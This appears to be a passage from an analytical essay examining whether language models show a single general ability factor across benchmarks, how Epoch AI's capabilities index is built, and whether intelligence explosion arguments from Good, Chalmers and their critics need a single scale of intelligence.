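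Suppose the mind contains a thousand small, independent abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so they correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests explains 55% of the variance, well within the range for human test scores. Yet only about one of the thousand abilities contributes to all ten tests.

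According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, so reading and mathematical skill come to correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Under both Thomson's theory and mutualism, psychometric g exists, at least in a limited form, but psychological g does not.

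The theories differ on what happens when someone improves one ability. If a single capacity causes all the scores, improving it raises all of them. On Thomson's account, training a few small abilities helps only on the tests that use them. If mutualism is right, the benefit gradually spreads to other abilities.

### One factor among language models

Language models' scores on different tests also correlate positively with one another (a "positive manifold"). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They also found a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. According to Krakauer, this factor accounted for about 66% of the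 variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

One factor also dominates in later studies of newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance and had a correlation above 0.76 with each benchmark.

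Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, we would expect a much bigger gap between those two medians. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

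Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *AI Cartography* by fitting six rival structures to the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. One structure had only a general factor, and another had six unconnected factors, one for each benchmark. They chose a structure that combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error in predicting answers left out of the fitting was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the general factor alone, so the separate factors help a little.

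Some studies find more factors. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that kept eight, using the lenient Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance explained. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried every number of dimensions from one to twelve and chose four. As Zhu points out, the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data.

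### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI cites the agreement between benchmarks as its reason for giving each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. With so many gaps, a plain average would make a model that had taken only hard tests look weak. The method avoids this by fitting the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together on the index's S-shaped curve. If two models have no tests in common, a third model that shares tests with both can link them.

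The size of a unit is as arbitrary as the zero point, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores the same. Ho and colleagues set both the unit and the zero point using one benchmark, WinoGrande, while the public index uses two reference models.

The original version chose the values that best fit the actual scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each model and narrows it as scores are added, so Epoch AI can publish a 90% interval with each estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because a score near 0% or 100% is compatible with many levels of ability.

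Two equally difficult benchmarks can affect a model's ECI score differently. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an abstract reasoning test, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models near that difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it. A benchmark's influence on a model's score depends partly on how close the model is to the benchmark's difficulty, whereas an ordinary average gives each benchmark a fixed weight.

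This method can't show that models have several abilities, because the formula allows each model only one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't cleanly capture what a model can do, but they assumed one for simplicity, to see whether the results would still be useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in actual scores. The ability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variance in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), even though the time horizons were not an input. The median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%.

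Some of the prediction errors differed by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies had trained their models for different things.

### Claudiness

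Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the first component leaves unexplained. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from similar cases. The first component explains about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight on it. That share is smaller than in the studies above, perhaps because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied.

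The second component is only borderline statistically significant, but it is easy to interpret. It has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of actions, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst saw the weights and recognized the pattern as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

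Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. The contingent explanation has no close counterpart in the debate about people, because no one designs people to do well on a list of tests.

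Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be better evidence. However, developers might buy such data even if training on one task helped a great deal with others.

The pattern has partly faded since then. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models still did better at software than their overall scores suggested, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall scores in mathematics. If Anthropic closed the gap through extra work on mathematics, that would favor the contingent explanation. Evidence that mathematics and software had improved at different speeds over several years would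 also help, but Epoch AI's scores for separate fields can't provide it, because the method rescales each field to advance at the same overall pace as the general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not prepared for and checking whether the general factor still predicts the results. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, which is evidence for a deep general ability. But scores on the picture version of one test, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Puzzles of this kind have been public for decades, so we can't be sure they were unusual for the models.

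### Models released years apart

A strong general factor can appear even if abilities are unrelated. Suppose models' scores in mathematics and coding are uncorrelated within any given year, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the average in both rises by 10 points a year. If we pool equal numbers of models from five consecutive years, the two tests correlate at 0.89. With ten such tests, the first principal component would explain 90% of the variance.

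Collections of model scores often span years. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks.

Krakauer and Zhu both correct for this by subtracting the part of each score that the release date predicts and repeating the analysis. The table shows the share of variance that the first component or factor explains. Krakauer's figures are shares of total variance, and Zhu's are shares of the common variance among three factors. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering.

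| Study | Tests | Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 models | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer | 4 | 22 models | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu | 12 | 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu | 12 | 89 distinct models | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The general factor shrinks in every case but remains large. The average correlation among Krakauer's five tests falls from 0.82 to 0.71, still far above the zero in the imaginary example. The size of the drop is uncertain, especially in Zhu's main sample, where the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

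In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor among models on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, Kearns found that subtracting what model size predicts lowered the average correlation on the leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

Whether to make such corrections depends on the question. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, vocabulary and running speed will correlate strongly because older children are better at both. That doesn't help a teacher work out whether the best reader in one class is also the fastest runner. But correcting for age would hide the older children's real advantage. Zhu makes the same point about release dates, since newer models contain real improvements. Similarly, if larger networks are better at most things because they are larger, size is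 a cause of the general factor, not a distortion. The uncorrected factor is the right one for comparing a new model with one from 2023, while the corrected one is more relevant when choosing between two models released in the same month.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models after that. Four models are too few for parallel analysis on four tests, and no sample large enough for it had a significant second factor. In Zhu's data from July 2026, which cover newer models and different tests, the first component accounts for 79% of the total variance. This figure is hard to compare with Krakauer's, but we would expect a lower one if the general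 factor had been weakening steadily.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialization is that once he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations among five benchmarks turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability by losing some of another. But the calculation itself produces most of this result. The general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five scores must add up to about zero after the subtraction. A model with a positive score on one test must therefore have negative scores on others. If five quantities have equal variance and always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off.

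### Which tests and which models go in

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure and on which the models differ. If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, or every model gets full marks, the scores have no variance and the analyst has to drop the test. The method therefore can't detect a weakness that all the models share, however serious it is. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the profiles that Hendrycks and colleagues published. If every model in a study had that weakness, one factor could still explain nearly all the variance in their scores.

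The choice of benchmarks also determines what the factor mostly measures. If nine tests out of ten are about programming, the first component will largely be programming ability, whatever the analyst calls it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* acknowledges that more long-running benchmarks outside programming and mathematics would be useful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that benchmarks are largely a product of the models they measure. Benchmark makers know what current models can do, and developers work to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Nothing similar happens with human IQ tests, or at least not on the same scale.

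Near-duplicate tests cause a related problem. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that two of the six benchmarks on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.96, so an average of the six counts nearly the same thing twice. When they weighted the benchmarks at random, the model in first place changed 38% of the time. A strong general factor does not prevent this, because the leading models have similar scores.

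The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a positive correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the difference to model size and warn that the negative result is specific to that group. Selection alone can also produce negative correlations. For example, among models with similar total scores, those weaker in one subject must be stronger in another.

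Large samples may also contain less information than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many of the thousands of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. If one base model happens to be good at both mathematics and general knowledge, hundreds of its modified copies may be good at both too.

### Why the factor does not place people and models on one scale

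A general factor among people and another among AI models do not give a single scale for both. Each factor describes differences within its own group, and the same test may be hard for the two groups for different reasons. Epoch AI points out that the ECI measures how difficult tasks are for AI models, not for people. The index had no human baseline at launch, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

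Adding people to the index would require more than testing them, because one person's scores on different tests could correspond to very different index values. On Epoch AI's curves, a person who scored 98% on ARC-AGI and 20% on WeirdML would have an ECI of about 164 based on the first test and about 128 based on the second. That 36-point gap is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the person's place among the models would depend mainly on which test counted more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* extends the index to include human baselines and uses four separate axes.

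Haznitrama and colleagues found differences of this kind. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves and 0.90 when they couldn't, so remembering those moves was part of the difficulty for them. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information.

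The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for each participant. The typical rank correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. Only 11 people took part, and all ten models are now old. The two best models were also the most like people, so later models may be even more like them. But researchers have to test this, since a general factor among models would look the same whether or not the models found the same tests hard as people did.

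### How much a single score leaves out

Zhu's main question was whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that a general score misses. Two tests gave opposite results. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after correcting for release date. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, they do not, because parallel analysis keeps only one factor.

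For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance on the economic benchmarks, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it also appeared on most of the other eight benchmarks. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

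Both results can be right because the tests have different standards. With only 96 configurations, random data can easily produce a fairly large second component, so parallel analysis keeps a real one only if it is larger still. A much smaller component can still measurably improve predictions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found the same thing with far more data, about 14 million answers from 1,000 models to the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ability in science and technical subjects correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, yet a statistical model with two dimensions predicted unseen answers better than a model with one. So even this one test involves more than one ability, though few people would need to distinguish them.

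Zhu's 77% implies that a single score is a good guide to which of two AI models will do better on another test when the gap between them is large, but a poor one when it is small. Assuming that prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model that leads another by one standard deviation on the average of eleven benchmarks has about a 90% chance of leading on the twelfth. The chance is above 99% with a lead of two standard deviations, but only about 63% with a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation. Two models that tie on the average will typically differ by about half a standard deviation on the twelfth benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, roughly tie on the ECI, but their results differed considerably when Hong graded their work by hand.

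These odds apply to benchmarks that resemble the other eleven, and to a sample in which much of the spread in scores comes from differences in release date. Models released in the same month usually have closer average scores, so the average is more often little better than a guess for comparing them.

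## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

The general factor summarizes how abilities correlate across models that people have already built. The intelligence explosion argument is about machines that other machines would design, so nobody can test how those machines' abilities correlate. Its supporters must make assumptions about how each generation compares with the last, and some steps of the argument require much stronger assumptions than others.

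### Good's machine

The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) before rebuilding it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

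This definition requires a machine to be better than people at every intellectual activity, so nobody needs to weigh mathematics against poetry to decide whether it qualifies. The argument would fail with a definition based on an average, because a machine could beat people on average and still be worse at designing machines.

After the first machine, Good's argument depends only on the ability to design machines. Suppose the best people score 5 for machine design and 5 for persuasion, and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 7 for both. It builds a successor that scores 9 for design and 6 for persuasion. Neither machine is better at both, but the successor is the better designer and can continue the process. The argument therefore works without a single ranking of minds, as long as each machine is better at design than its maker.

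But a series of ever better designers doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. If successive machines score 7, 8, 8.5 and 8.75 for design, and the gains keep halving, every machine builds a better one but none reaches 9. In his argument, Good doesn't address the size of each improvement.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted a version precise enough that critics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

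1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war or a decision not to build a successor could be a defeater. He also assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system. Without a way to compare intelligence between systems, he says, the notions of AI+ and AI++ don't make sense.

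Premise 1 can be defended without a single measure of intelligence. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. An accurate simulation of an average person would have the same abilities as that person, so the two would score the same however those abilities were weighted. A system built in another way will probably be better than people at some things and worse at others, so whether it has reached the level of an average human depends on the weights.

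Premise 2 relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating brains may not be either, because a more exact copy of a person is no smarter than the person. Machine learning is a better candidate. The premise requires an order that places AI+ above the most intelligent human, but not a measure of how far above. If the improved system beat everyone at everything, that dominance would be enough to establish the order.

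The two premises are easiest to defend for different kinds of AI. A brain simulation clearly reaches human level but may be hard to extend, while machine learning is easy to extend but produces systems with uneven abilities. Chalmers expects brain simulations to help researchers find an extendible method, which would partly solve this problem.

Premise 3 and the argument for it both require an interval scale of intelligence, on which the sizes of differences can be compared. The premise requires one because the definition of AI++ compares the size of two gaps. In the argument, Chalmers uses δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ (AI₁) and its creator (AI₀). If every machine in the series can create one that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will cover any gap.

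The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases could approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that he has ruled this out by requiring every increase to be at least δ. That is correct, but someone still has to show that each machine could make an improvement that large.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers expects such improvements because of the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design should be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. With gains of 10% per generation, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

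The thesis fails if returns diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that a relatively small difference in design ability led Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. But it's hard to say why that difference counts as small. Judged by its results, it would be enormous, and the example would no longer show a small gain producing a large one.

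A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, and training teachers is a teaching activity. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are themselves 10% better at teaching, and expects the limits of the human brain to reduce the gains over time.

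Teaching is a much narrower ability than intelligence, and we could imagine ranking every teacher on one scale, but there would still be no teaching explosion. A single ranking is therefore not enough to support premise 3. In his reply, Chalmers says the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible minds. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on these two issues.

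### Why acceleration needs intervals

Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The table shows the same five generations of machines on three scales.

| Scale | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
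| Steady | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Leveling off | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |

All three scales put the machines in the same order. The gains grow on the doubling scale, stay the same on the steady scale and shrink on the last, where no machine reaches 2. The order alone gives no reason to prefer one scale over the others.

Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions are a weak basis for a forecast, because people have little experience judging how much minds differ in intelligence when all of them far exceed our own.

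A better answer is that relabeling the machines doesn't change what they can do. If the fifth machine can design a working fusion reactor, it can do so on all three scales. The claim that machines will eventually reach a particular level of performance therefore needs only an order, unlike the claim that their intelligence is growing at an accelerating rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly notes that definitions can't affect physical reality, though he usually defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. If a machine could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, it would hardly matter whether we called the machine intelligent. He suggests studying growth in quantities we can observe more directly.

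The difficulty is finding a quantity that also measures AI ability in general. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure does. To get from a score to a claim about ability, we have to infer what the test measures and then how that relates to the ability we care about. Both inferences usually preserve the order of the scores. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

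Treating METR's time horizon as a direct measure of ability has strange consequences, even though it looks more promising because it has a true zero, its ratios are meaningful, and it has grown exponentially. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that 426-minute increase would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

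The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, steady growth in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, for example, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside programmers METR timed. Some of that difference probably came from knowing the code, and few people would infer that the engineers were ten times as able.

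Both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index show faster progress from 2024, which could be good evidence of acceleration if the two measures were independent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that they may share a distortion. Developers began releasing reasoning models at about the same time as benchmark makers published many new reasoning tests, which separate models more sharply than older tests do. The time-horizon tasks may have a similar shift from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. The essay calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, so it is a reason to doubt the apparent acceleration but doesn't show that progress was steady.

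Human IQ scores have the same limitation. The economist Robin Hanson told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three IQ points per decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best. But a classical IQ test ranks people and fits the ranks to a bell curve, so it can't show how much more intelligent a population would be after gaining 90 points, or how far that would take it toward AI++.

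### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth that would have to follow. If intelligence goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the absolute gain increases but the relative gain stays at 100%, so exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense.

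Exponential growth may also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity within a finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

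Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth doesn't provide it. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Later projections showed population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, the semiconductor industry sustained Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold, so it had to devote far more people and money to research. In medicine, the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

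This argument is stronger than any comparison of growth curves for "intelligence", because we can count drugs and dollars. Thorstad also notices the problem of scale. When he discusses a claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, he says it may be appropriate to ask what kind of intelligence could have grown that much.

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration. Chips kept improving because companies increased their research effort faster than the problems got harder. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would supply much of the extra effort. Thorstad's examples show that research effort would probably have to increase a great deal, but not that it would fall short.

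### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly rejects the single intelligence ranking that the premises assume. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". For example, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, but its other abilities are limited. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, more like the Cambrian explosion of animal forms than a nuclear explosion.

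The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one mind could be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has many dimensions. He compared intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each is far better at every one of those skills.

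Felten is right that dominance gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning. A commenter on his post objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. Dominance in intelligence is therefore harder to verify, but the idea is still meaningful.

Kelly's second argument is that no one system will do everything better than people. He says that engineers can't optimize every dimension at once, and that no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. This is a prediction about what people will build, so evidence could support or refute it. The argument from tradeoffs is most convincing when two systems have the same resources. A system with more resources can match or beat an older one in every domain tested, as GPT-5 did against GPT-4 in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Kelly could still be right about humans,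 since a machine could outperform every earlier machine at every task and still be worse than people at some of them.

Kelly also claims that there is no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, however anyone measures it. METR has since introduced a measure, the time horizon, that has grown exponentially. But without a meaningful scale, nobody can establish whether intelligence as a whole is growing exponentially.

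Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions. If so, machines will meet Good's definition only when they have passed people at every intellectual activity, but an explosion could begin when they pass people at designing machines. Chalmers also notes that an explosion need not start at human level. A system far below people overall could start one if it could improve itself or design better successors.

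### A theory of betterness and a shifting definition

Hanson's "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether intelligence is a single thing that can be improved. He imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, more organized and better at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person could rule the world. Hanson thinks fears of an intelligence explosion are similar to this story, because an "intelligent" system is one with many useful capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all. One exception is removing a handicap, as when a drug that has clouded someone's thinking wears off. He leaves open the possibility of an explosion, but wants clearer signs that a powerful general theory of intelligence exists.

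A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that nothing connects a better cup of tea with a better car, whereas many kinds of intelligent behavior could plausibly share a mechanism. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such a theory was unlikely to add great power. Another commenter argued that no theory is needed, because someone running a mind on a computer could add neurons, check whether the mind solved mazes better, and keep the changes that worked.

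The history of language models supports the second commenter. Developers have improved many abilities by training larger networks on more text, without a comprehensive theory of intelligence. Hanson is still partly right if those abilities correlate because developers work on each of them separately, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. An AI system that improved its successors would then also have to do much of that separate work.

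Fodor makes a related criticism in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), arguing that Bostrom's book sometimes uses "intelligence" for the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, sometimes for a single measurable quantity, and sometimes for skill at prediction and planning. An AI that beats people at all cognitive tasks would be better than they are at building AI, but exponential growth in intelligence requires a single quantity that can feed back into its own growth.

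A simple equation shows why. In a summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, Sotala compares spending the interest on a bond with reinvesting it. If the owner spends it, the total interest grows in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, the investment y follows

dy/dt = m × y

where m is the interest rate, and y grows exponentially. The equation works because y is an amount of money. Fodor's objection is that a collection of separate abilities provides no such y. If intelligence is instead a single score, like an IQ, nothing guarantees that a machine with a high score will be good at building AI.

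Fodor is right that Bostrom can't infer growth in every ability from superiority in every ability. But a commenter on Fodor's essay replied that an AI could improve several variables at once, and this is mathematically possible if each ability has its own equation, with the others among its inputs. Good's argument avoids part of the problem, because a machine that beats people at everything is by definition better at designing machines. Good would still need a reason to expect the machine's other abilities to improve along with its design ability.

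### Chalmers's version without general intelligence

When Chalmers drops his simplifying assumption, he replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that increases when G increases enough. He suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of H. If we can create systems with more G than we have, then absent defeaters, G will explode, and so will H.

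To make this precise, Chalmers gives every system x a positive number G(x) that orders systems by the capacity. He writes G′(x) for the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if it meets two conditions:

- People can create a system with more G than they have, so G′(people) > G(people).
- For any two systems a and b in the line of descent from people, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

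The second condition applies the proportionality thesis to a single capacity, G. The line of descent includes only systems created through a sequence in which G keeps rising.

Suppose people have a G of 10 and can build a machine with a G of at most 12. The machine has 1.2 times as much G as its makers, so it can build one with at least 1.2 × 12 = 14.4. That machine can build one with at least 17.28, and so on. If each machine builds the best successor it can, G increases at least a hundredfold within 26 generations.

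The link to H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G above which every system in the line of descent exceeds that level of H. For example, a hundredfold increase in H might require a thousandfold increase in G, which in the same illustration would take up to 38 generations instead of 26.

Chalmers weakens the conditions further. They need to hold only for one type of system, such as a particular family of designs, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach the level in question. G and H could also amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself. And G need not increase a system's own H if it increases the system's ability to create others with H. For example, a brilliant designer might not be happy but could be good at creating happy systems.

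This version does not require a single ranking of minds. The machines in the series could be worse than people at many things, and two of them could have no overall ranking, as long as G keeps rising and H rises as a result. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) therefore calls the dispute over general intelligence a "red herring". That is a fair answer to the objection that an explosion makes no sense without general intelligence.

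Chalmers's version still depends on the scale for G. If we replace the values 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.28 with their logarithms, the order stays the same but the proportionality condition fails, because the ratio between successive values shrinks. Conversely, if we relabel the machines in the earlier series from 7, 8, 8.5 and 8.75 to 1, 2, 4 and 8, they appear to satisfy the condition even though their design ability levels off.

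Relabeling G in this way can't produce more H, however. If curing a disease takes a design ability of 10 on the original scale, the machines in that series will never cure it, whatever numbers we give them. The condition that links G to H uses only the order of the systems, so it still holds after relabeling. An argument that an explosion would matter therefore has to show that G will rise far enough to produce particular abilities we care about, not just that G will reach a large number.

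We know little about whether the link would hold in machines that AI systems design. The general factor gives some reason to think it would, since models that are better at programming also tend to be better at other things. But that correlation comes from models whose developers wanted them to be good at many things. A machine that built its successors only to do AI research might improve their programming and leave their persuasion or judgment largely unchanged. Chalmers thinks it plausible that the ability to create systems with a given skill will correlate with G more strongly than the skill itself does. That would help the argument if a very good AI researcher could train a successor in whatever skills it lacked, but skills that nobody can grade reliably would be hard to train.

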